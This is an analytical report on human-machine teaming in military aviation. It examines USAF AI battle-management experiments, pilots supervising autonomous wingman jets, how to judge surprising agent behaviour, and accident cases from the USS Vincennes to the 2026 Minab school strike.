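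The pairs also had little in common with a team whose members depend on each other. In all but two of the 370 cases, the AI offered one or more answers and the person decided. Almost none of the cases resembled a patrol jet that flies its own route while the pilot does something else. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, because there would have been no solo score to compare. The analysis therefore leaves out some of the best reasons for forming a team, such as putting sensors where no pilot can safely go.

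Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, one referee argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch unusual errors, even where the AI is better on average. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published paper that it may be worth including people for this reason, and recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are.

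Suppose a jet working alone misclassifies 200 of 10,000 contacts, and five of those errors lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft. When a pilot checks the jet's work, the pair makes 300 errors, but only one leads to such an attack. The jet alone is more accurate, 98% to 97%, but the pair is the better choice if attacking a friendly aircraft is more than 26 times as bad as an error that doesn't lead to one.

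An experiment of the usual size could not detect this difference. If 100 participants each judged 30 contacts, the jet alone would make, on average, only one or two of the disastrous errors across the whole experiment. The referee's argument also depends on people catching such errors, and the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator did not catch them.

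## Military exercises and flight tests

Armed forces can test human-machine teams with trained personnel, competing tasks and sometimes real aircraft, which most of the pooled experiments lacked. However, they usually publish much less about their methods. The US Air Force has released striking figures for software that helps plan air operations, but far less about how well pilots cope with directing uncrewed jets.

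### Software for battle managers

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. During each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, programmers built software for battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation and help decide how to deal with each threat. Battle managers then tried the software in simulated combat. In May 2026, a wargame called MASH (the M stands for "Multi") linked several tools.

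| Event | What the software did | Who built it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Worked out which actions towards an aircraft, ship or other object were possible, allowed and desirable | Four companies and a military team | US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Six companies and a military team | US Air Force battle managers |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafted courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling it would need | Six companies and a military team | US, Canadian and British personnel |
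| MASH, May 2026 | Identified objects, chose capabilities to deal with them and drafted courses of action | Six companies and a military team | US Air Force and Space Force personnel |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software. Henley's (2025) Air Force public affairs article, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means the same error rate, the software also produced more wrong answers for someone to catch.

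Everyone worked without the software first, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed, though probably not a sevenfold gain. A second group that worked unaided in both phases would have shown how much practice helped.

The claims for DASH 2 were larger. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

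A person checking 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The department also says that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, a list of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid recommendations. The extra options are therefore useful only if the software ranks them well, or if a commander needs many attacks at once.

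Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led DASH 2, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud that would interfere with it.

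Claude thought the two-week schedule had left too little time to build in checks, and he expected that people would have to review such plans for the foreseeable future. His figure of ten plans to three is a much smaller advantage than the department's figure of 30 times more options, so he and the department were probably counting different things.

### The best software against human planners

DASH 3 produced the best-known result. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, another Air Force article, Henley (2026) reports that 97% of the plans from the best software were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and only 48% of those were viable and valid. Henley also writes that the software took less than a minute and was "up to 90% faster". A 90% cut would reduce 19 minutes to 1.9 minutes, so these figures don't all seem to come from the same comparison.

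Neither percentage measures the performance of a human-machine team. To test for augmentation or synergy, the Air Force would also need to know what share of the plans that people completed with the software's help were valid. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The time people spent finishing those plans should count towards the team's total. If someone needed five minutes to check and complete a plan that the software drafted in one, the team would take six minutes. That would still save more than two-thirds of the 19 minutes, but less than the headline figure.

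Choosing the best tool after the test also makes the software look better. Suppose seven tools each have an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and the Air Force judges 20 plans from each. The highest score would average about 95% through luck alone. Such luck can't explain a lead of 49 percentage points over people, but the average score across all the tools would be a better measure of the software's general performance.

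Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they normally worked with. The 48% therefore probably understates how well experienced planners would do on familiar problems.

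People and software received the same unfamiliar briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under pressure, which gives software an advantage in a crisis. However, the company with the 97% score had first reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In an actual operation, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed, and the time this took would reduce the software's lead. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

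The test was particularly weak on weather. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers announced events such as a closed airfield themselves. Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosted the experiment, called it a key focus in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. They could both be right if the crews had to discuss the weather but the software received little data on it. Either way, DASH 3 was a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described.

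The organisers also reported seeing no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output from the AI. This is reassuring about invented facts, but less so about plans that combine real facts badly. In the infrared example, the weapon and the target both exist, but the plan fails because there is cloud between them.

All these results come from press articles and interviews. The articles do not report how many plans were judged, how the other tools scored, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. With those details, outside researchers could calculate how uncertain the 97% figure is and check whether the judges might have favoured either side.

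The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance wing collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the U.S. Department of War article gives no figures for either. These articles offer only anecdotal evidence on trust. Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic and said her trust grew as she used the software. Her trust may have been well calibrated, since she also noticed that the plans were incomplete, but one participant's account can't show whether others learned to recognise bad plans.

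### Three tools in a row

MASH tested whether tools from different companies could work in sequence. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports that one tool identified objects, another chose capabilities to deal with them, and a third drafted courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions, as in the earlier experiments.

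Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that with the software it could complete five or six in the same time. He called the software's options accurate but gave no error rate. His team had also had another week of practice, which may explain some of the improvement.

Mistakes can build up when each tool relies on the one before it. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, all three steps will be right only 73% of the time. Someone who sees only the final plans may not realise that the software misidentified the object at the start.

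Where people take part in the sequence therefore matters. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human "in the loop" helps create the decision, while a human "on the loop" makes the final choice after the computer has made, sorted and ranked the recommendations. Finney said that a person would always make that choice. But the ranking may already have largely determined that choice, as with software that shows a pilot only the top three threats. The Air Force could test this by planting an identification error in the first tool's output and recording whether, and how quickly, crews in each role noticed it.

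### Pilots directing uncrewed jets

An F-22 pilot had also directed an MQ-20 four months before the February 2026 flight. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* (2026) describes the October 2025 flight, which General Atomics paid for and in which the pilot controlled the MQ-20 with a tablet. A vice-president of the company has conceded that it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons.

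SlashGear reports that the February flight replaced the tablet-based system with government software on the F-22 and an interface called Bashi, and describes the new setup as more seamless. The article gives no measurement to support this, such as how long the pilot spent looking at the interface or how many errors the pilot made. It isn't clear that the flight did without a tablet, because Airforce Technology calls Bashi a tablet in its report on another test.

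In that test, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used Bashi to send commands to an airborne MQ-20 during a three-and-a-half-hour flight. The main achievement was a working link to an aircraft beyond the line of sight. Because the pilot wasn't flying the F-35, the test can't show whether a pilot could command the MQ-20 while flying another aircraft.

According to Stassis, the F-22 pilot acted as a "quarterback" in the October 2026 flight with the YFQ-44A, a purpose-built jet, giving high-level orders that the drone's software interpreted and carried out. Singsit (2026) notes in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that the pilot kept the higher-level tactical decisions, but that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, simulated combat tasks or autonomy software.

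Without those details, outsiders can't judge how much the software had to decide on its own. Protecting a tanker requires far more decisions by the software than flying to a set point and circling. Neither Stassis nor Singsit reports any measurement of the pilot's workload or trust.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 used to test AI, carries pilots who can take over. For the Have Remy project, engineers trained software in varied simulations to evade missiles and chose the best versions for flight. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that the pilots took off, used a tablet to hand control to the software and stood by while it manoeuvred against simulated missiles. The software chose how to fly each manoeuvre, but the pilots could still end the test.

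This arrangement is a good way to test whether software can fly safely, but it provides less evidence about teamwork in combat. The pilots standing by could concentrate on the AI, whereas an F-22 pilot would have to divide their attention between the AI and other work. The article also doesn't report how often the pilots took over. That number would be useful if testers also recorded whether each takeover was necessary, because a pilot may intervene out of distrust when nothing is wrong.

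The War Zone mentions a case from earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which a pilot switched off the AI before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him. The pilot clearly distrusted the AI, but judging whether he was right requires knowing what it would have done next. Testers could investigate this by replaying the flight in a simulator with the AI left on.

Large exercises can show whether these arrangements work when many aircraft have to coordinate. On 3 December, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Exercise Emerald Flag. The Air Force planned to fly them with crewed fighters on an offensive mission against enemy air power. The report appeared as the jets arrived, so it has no results.

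### Workload and trust in the cockpit

Senior officers describe workload as an unsolved problem. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, an Air Force acquisition official, said in December 2026 that pilots risked drowning in data once engineers connected all the sensors and aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, adds that it is unclear how many jets the Air Force expects one pilot to direct. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight.

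The pilot's workload would vary widely across that range. Suppose each jet sends one message a minute and the pilot needs five seconds to read and answer it. Three jets would take up 15 seconds of every minute, and eight would take up 40. This calculation leaves out the work of remembering which jet is doing what.

Cropsey wants an interface that hides the system's complexity, as a phone's does. That should help with routine orders, but a very simple display may also hide the information a pilot needs to catch a mistake. Such mistakes can be harder to undo than those on a phone, since a pilot who picks the wrong target may not be able to correct the error.

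Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, argues in Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* that adding iPads and data feeds to a helicopter overloads its pilots. He wants drones to share information with each other and manoeuvre around threats without consulting the pilots about every sighting. He recalls that the crews of the Army's former scout helicopters didn't call him "every two seconds", because they knew how to manoeuvre and what he needed.

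Baker could work with so few messages because he and the scout crews had a shared mental model. He asks for something similar from drones, saying crews need to know how the drones will react. A drone that rarely reports and often does something unexpected would be hard to work with, because the pilot would have to keep checking on it.

Officers also see exercises as a way to build trust. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who helps prepare the Air Force to use the new jets, told a conference that small steps such as Emerald Flag would produce "intangibles like trust", which he considered as valuable as the technical lessons. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, also stresses simulations and exercises.

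More trust is an improvement only if the jets are reliable enough to justify it. Defense Daily's *AI Maturity for Fighter Missions Looms As Big Challenge for CCA* reported in October 2026 that AI maturity was still a significant challenge for the programme. If pilots return from an exercise trusting every function equally, they may have learned too little about where the AI is weak.

Testers could measure how well pilots' trust in a jet matches its performance, and they could do so without interrupting a flight. Before each sortie, pilots could estimate the chance that the jet would complete each task, such as holding its position or identifying an aircraft. After many sorties, testers could compare the estimates with the results. If pilots gave a task an 80% chance and the jet completed it half the time, they trusted that function too much. Unlike a general trust rating, the estimates would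 be on the same scale as the jet's success rate.

### Surprising and still correct

A fighter test pilot's 2026 essay in War on the Rocks gives the most detailed account of supervising one of these jets. He compares the job to that of a dog handler. His training had taught him to stop whenever a machine surprised him, but with an autonomous agent he had to allow for behaviour that was "both correct and unexpected".

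Pilots have had less of this problem with conventional automation. When an ordinary uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its operator, it follows a fixed set of approved actions, so the operator can reasonably treat any other behavior as a malfunction.

The essay illustrates this with a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly and keep following the boundary. An agent might cut across the area to cover more ground. A pilot watching the jet turn would not know whether the new route was a better search pattern or the software had misunderstood the boundary.

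One first-hand account describes an agent's error on the first live flight of the programme's autonomy software in one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed while staying inside an area on the map, which would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, so the test pilot commanded it to a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision.

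Unlike a combat pilot, he had a test team that controlled the conditions and always had an expert on call. The incident shows why operators need guidance, but it doesn't support his claim that they should be more open to surprises, because overriding the aircraft was the traditional response and apparently the right one. The essay's example of a useful surprise, the shortcut across the patrol area, is hypothetical.

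### The case for an agent manual

The test pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents that would apply to any aircraft with the same autonomy software. Most existing manuals cover one type of aircraft, although those for flight test and medical evacuation cover many. He has reviewed three draft volumes on operating collaborative combat aircraft and says that operators still have no guidance on judging whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken".

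He rejects three alternatives. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the jets, but he thinks the people who fight with the jets should decide what is useful. Aircraft manuals could include a warning to expect the unexpected, but this is too vague to help anyone. The Pentagon could amend its directive on autonomous weapons, but that document is too general to guide the use of particular functions.

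The proposed manual would classify tasks by how difficult they are for the agent. A pilot who has spent 20 years supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to fly strike missions in a B-2 bomber. But an agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of a different shape. If so, pilots who rely on their own sense of difficulty will watch the agent most closely at the wrong times. The essay reports no test of this possibility.

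The manual would also express risk as a probability and account for how much attention the operator can spare. Before a mission, operators would compare the information the agent was likely to receive that day with its training data. They would also know which of the agent's actions they were responsible for as conditions changed. The test pilot expects agents could one day control the aircraft from engine start to landing, but he leaves the choice of targets and the use of weapons to people.

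A single manual for all aircraft could be quicker to update. If agents on one type of jet started taking shortcuts, the Air Force could send the same advice to every unit using the software. It would still have to check that the advice suited each aircraft, because a turn that is harmless for a slow jet could take a faster one out of its area.

### Mistaking a fault for ingenuity

Pilots who are told to expect surprises from automation may mistake its faults for clever decisions. In signal detection terms, this advice can shift their criterion towards acceptance without improving their ability to tell faults from sound decisions. This would be a form of automation bias that pilots could justify by citing the manual.

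How much to trust an agent's surprising action depends partly on how often the agent fails. The figures below are invented and assume that 75% of the agent's faults look surprising, compared with 5% of its sound decisions, and that jamming makes faults five times as common.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | Normal conditions | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that look surprising | 15 | 75 |
| Faults that look normal | 5 | 25 |
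| Sound decisions that look surprising | 49 | 45 |
| Share of surprises that are faults | 23% | 63% |

In normal conditions, most of the agent's unexpected actions are sound decisions, and a pilot who overrode all of them would waste much of what the agent can do. When an enemy is jamming the sensors, most of them are faults, so the same unexpected turn should worry the pilot more. The table also shows that a pilot who checked only the unexpected actions would miss a quarter of the faults in each condition.

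The pilot must also consider the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a surprising action is a fault, *L* the cost of letting a fault continue, and *K* the cost of stopping a sound action. Overriding the agent is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × K, or p > K / (K + L)

Suppose the jet turns towards another friendly aircraft, and a collision would be 99 times as bad as losing a good tactical move. The pilot should then override the jet if the chance of a fault is above 1%, as it is in both columns of the table. If the jet is alone and a fault would be only twice as bad as losing the move, the threshold is 33%, so the pilot should let the jet continue in normal conditions and override it under jamming.

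No pilot could do this calculation in combat, but manual writers could do it beforehand and turn the results into simple rules for each task. For example, pilots might be required to override any unexpected turn within a certain distance of another aircraft. This fits the test pilot's wish for guidance based on probabilities, and it would be much more useful than a general instruction to judge surprises on their merits.

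Reliable probabilities are hard to get. If an agent completes a task 300 times without a fault, its true fault rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That is too uncertain to rule out an override near another aircraft. Testers would also need enough trials in each important condition, and would have to repeat some of them after a software update. Simulators can supply many more trials than flights can, but only for conditions they represent properly, and DASH 3 could not fully simulate the weather.

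Pilots could also ask the agent for an explanation, but a message that the jet was cutting the corner to cover more ground would help only a pilot who had time to check the route independently.

It may be safer to limit the harm that an unexpected maneuver can cause. For example, if the jet has its own altitude band, the pilot can let it make an unusual turn without risking a collision, as long as it stays inside that band. This would restrict the jet somewhat and would not work in a close dogfight, but the pilot would have fewer surprises to judge quickly.

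The Air Force could test the manual in a simulator before relying on it. Pilots with and without the manual would see the same mix of faults and sound but unexpected decisions. If the manual works, pilots who have it should override more of the faults and fewer of the sound decisions. If they override fewer of both, the manual has only made them more accepting of what the system does.

Real missions will be harder to learn from. An agent's bad decision may succeed by luck, and its pilot may remember it as ingenious, while a sound decision may fail because it depended on information the agent could not have had. Debriefing teams would therefore have to examine the information available to the agent when it acted, as well as the result. Otherwise, the next edition of the manual could include a lucky mistake as an example of good judgment.

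## Accident investigations

Official reports on crashes and mistaken attacks usually give far more detail than press articles about exercises. The five cases below date from 1988 to 2019, and teamwork between people and machines failed in a different way in each.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars, computers and displays, tracked the airliner correctly. The US Department of Defense published Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the shootdown as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

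The airliner climbed steadily along a civilian air corridor. Its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with an identifying code, sent a civilian code, but people in the ship's combat centre reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. None of the recorded data contained that code, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Fogarty's team thought that an operator had probably left the identification equipment pointed at the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

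The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew then misread the Aegis data on altitude, speed and bearing. They concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers received no answer to his radio warnings. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, he fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard. The crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds earlier, though the Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time.

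Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to match. He found that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design gave the crew little help. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

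Without the recordings, the crew's mistake might have become the official account. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first told reporters that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

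Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how to show altitude on the large screens and how stress affects crews on such ships. The Navy later began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had valid clearances. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that would normally have alerted him to the conflict.

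Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate by radio so that they give opposite orders. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, sets out the last minute:

| Time | Event | Seconds to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend | 43 |
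| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | 36 |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev | 29 |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent | 13 |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster | 8 |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | 0 |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew was also descending, following its own TCAS instruction, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know that either crew had received a TCAS instruction, and he was talking to a third aircraft when the Boeing's crew reported theirs.

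The investigators gave two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instructions instead of TCAS's. They also identified organisational failures. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, tolerated having only one controller on duty at night. International rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, so regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported.

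This ambiguity was dangerous because TCAS works reliably only if both crews obey it. The investigators wrote that its design provided for only one response to a TCAS order, which was to follow it. A crew that obeyed the controller instead was therefore acting reasonably, but in a way the designers had not provided for. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it, and engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its orders when one aircraft does not comply.

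### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as a missile that homes in on radars. Its operators received no reply from the aircraft's identification transponder and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

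In each case the machine gave the operators a label and, if it was right, they had very little time before a missile hit them or the people they were protecting. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. The panel accepted that this would be necessary in a heavy missile attack. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly.

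Training had followed the same priorities. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded in a briefing that the officers in charge of engagements had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had "atrophied". They were least practised at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

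The Defense Science Board also criticised how poorly the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors, which could leave a battery relying almost entirely on its own radar. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel noted that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

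It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match. The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. More control would help only if operators also had better information, since a crew with more control might well still have fired if it saw the same label and got no transponder reply.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the software no longer prevents a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

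The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The probes recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was in a stall that the crew did not recognise. A stall warning had sounded for almost a minute without either pilot mentioning it.

The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the data became valid. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but did not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people. It was falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute with its nose 16 degrees up, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

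The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, describes how the crew of AF 447 did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it, were late to notice that the aircraft had left its flight path, and never diagnosed the stall. The pilots had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air, which would have been the clearest evidence of the stall. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) notes that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude.

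Airlines replaced the type of probe involved, and the BEA recommended more training in manual flying and stalls. The crew's lack of practice closely fits Bainbridge's argument about taking over from automation. But handling practice would not necessarily have helped a crew that misunderstood the aircraft's condition, since skilful flying towards the wrong goal can still cause a crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

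Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and other alerts indicated that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

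After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration issued instructions, so pilots knew more about MCAS by the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. When a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, as the instructions required. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel to raise the nose. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

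Indonesia's investigators found that regulators had approved MCAS based on incorrect assumptions and that pilots had too little information about how to deal with its failure, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). Boeing's main assumption was that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it quickly, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its simulator tests reproduced that movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots did not face the other alerts that the fault would set off.

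The crews in both accidents had to deal with all the alerts at once. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including one to test how pilots respond to all the alerts that a fault might trigger. Much of the laboratory research on takeovers is open to the same criticism, because only one thing fails at a time and the operator expects it.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months or more. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once for each event and leaves the pilot enough control to overcome it. Pilots must also train for its failure in a simulator, which is the only one of these changes that depends on the pilot diagnosing a problem.

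### An AI aid and the school in Minab

None of those machines learned from data or advised people as recent AI systems do. The Pentagon has investigated a much closer case but has not published the report. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the inquiry spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times carried its account as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

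These officials said the main military intelligence database still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed that builders had separated the school from the base by 2017. One analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the database used for targeting.

The outdated listing went into Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff plan attacks. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

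Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although the officials could not explain why. If so, they made the same kind of omission error as the students in Skitka's research. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company had since added a function that checks for such inconsistencies.

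The Defense Department had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts.

It is hard to say how much the AI mattered. The listing was wrong before it reached Maven, so planners using paper could have chosen the same building. A more plausible criticism is that the software let staff approve targets faster than people could verify them, and that some of those people thought the software was doing the verifying. Palantir's new function may catch similar errors, but it will also give staff more reason to leave the checking to Maven.

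United Nations investigators blamed the failure to verify the target. They concluded that the United States had acted recklessly and that the attack was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US State Department dismissed the findings as not credible, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. Pentagon officials planned to withhold their report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026) noted that the causes had still not been made public. Until the report appears, outsiders can't check the anonymous officials' account against the recorded data the way Fogarty checked the first accounts of the Vincennes incident.

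### Hidden states, short times and lost practice

In each case, someone lacked a fact about the machine that would have changed what they did. The facts differed in kind, so no single remedy would have supplied them all. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, so they needed a manual that described it. The Air France pilots probably knew that a stall warning could sound but not why it had stopped, so they needed a better display. The Vincennes crew needed to know which aircraft had sent the military code, and the staff planning the Minab attack needed to know how old their intelligence was.

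Lack of time explains some of these failures better than others. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to resolve the conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, and the Patriot operators could not safely wait for more evidence. But the Air France crew had over four minutes and the Lion Air crew had about 11, and the extra time did not help because they did not know what to check. In Minab the shortage of time was partly a choice, since commanders could have used Maven's speed to examine each target for longer instead of attacking more targets.

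Authority was least clear at Überlingen, where pilots received conflicting orders from two sources and had legitimate reason to obey either. The Patriot operators had formal authority over the machine but little independent basis for overruling it. On the 737 MAX, the pilots and MCAS undid each other's stabiliser movements. A rule about who is in charge would have settled the conflict at Überlingen, but it would have done little to help the Lion Air pilots, who were already trying to override MCAS.

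The evidence for lost practice is strongest in the Patriot and Air France cases, where official sources describe skills that people had stopped using or had never practised. It is weak in the other cases. Nobody had taught the Lion Air pilots how to deal with MCAS, so they could not have forgotten it, and Fogarty attributed the Vincennes crew's mistakes to stress and expectation. Bainbridge's argument therefore explains some of these accidents well, but not all of them.

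### Hindsight and the missing successes

An investigator knows which warning mattered and how the flight ended, and a timeline that highlights the important events makes the right decision look easier than it was. For the Lion Air pilots, the movement of the stabiliser was one of several problems, and the others may have looked more urgent.

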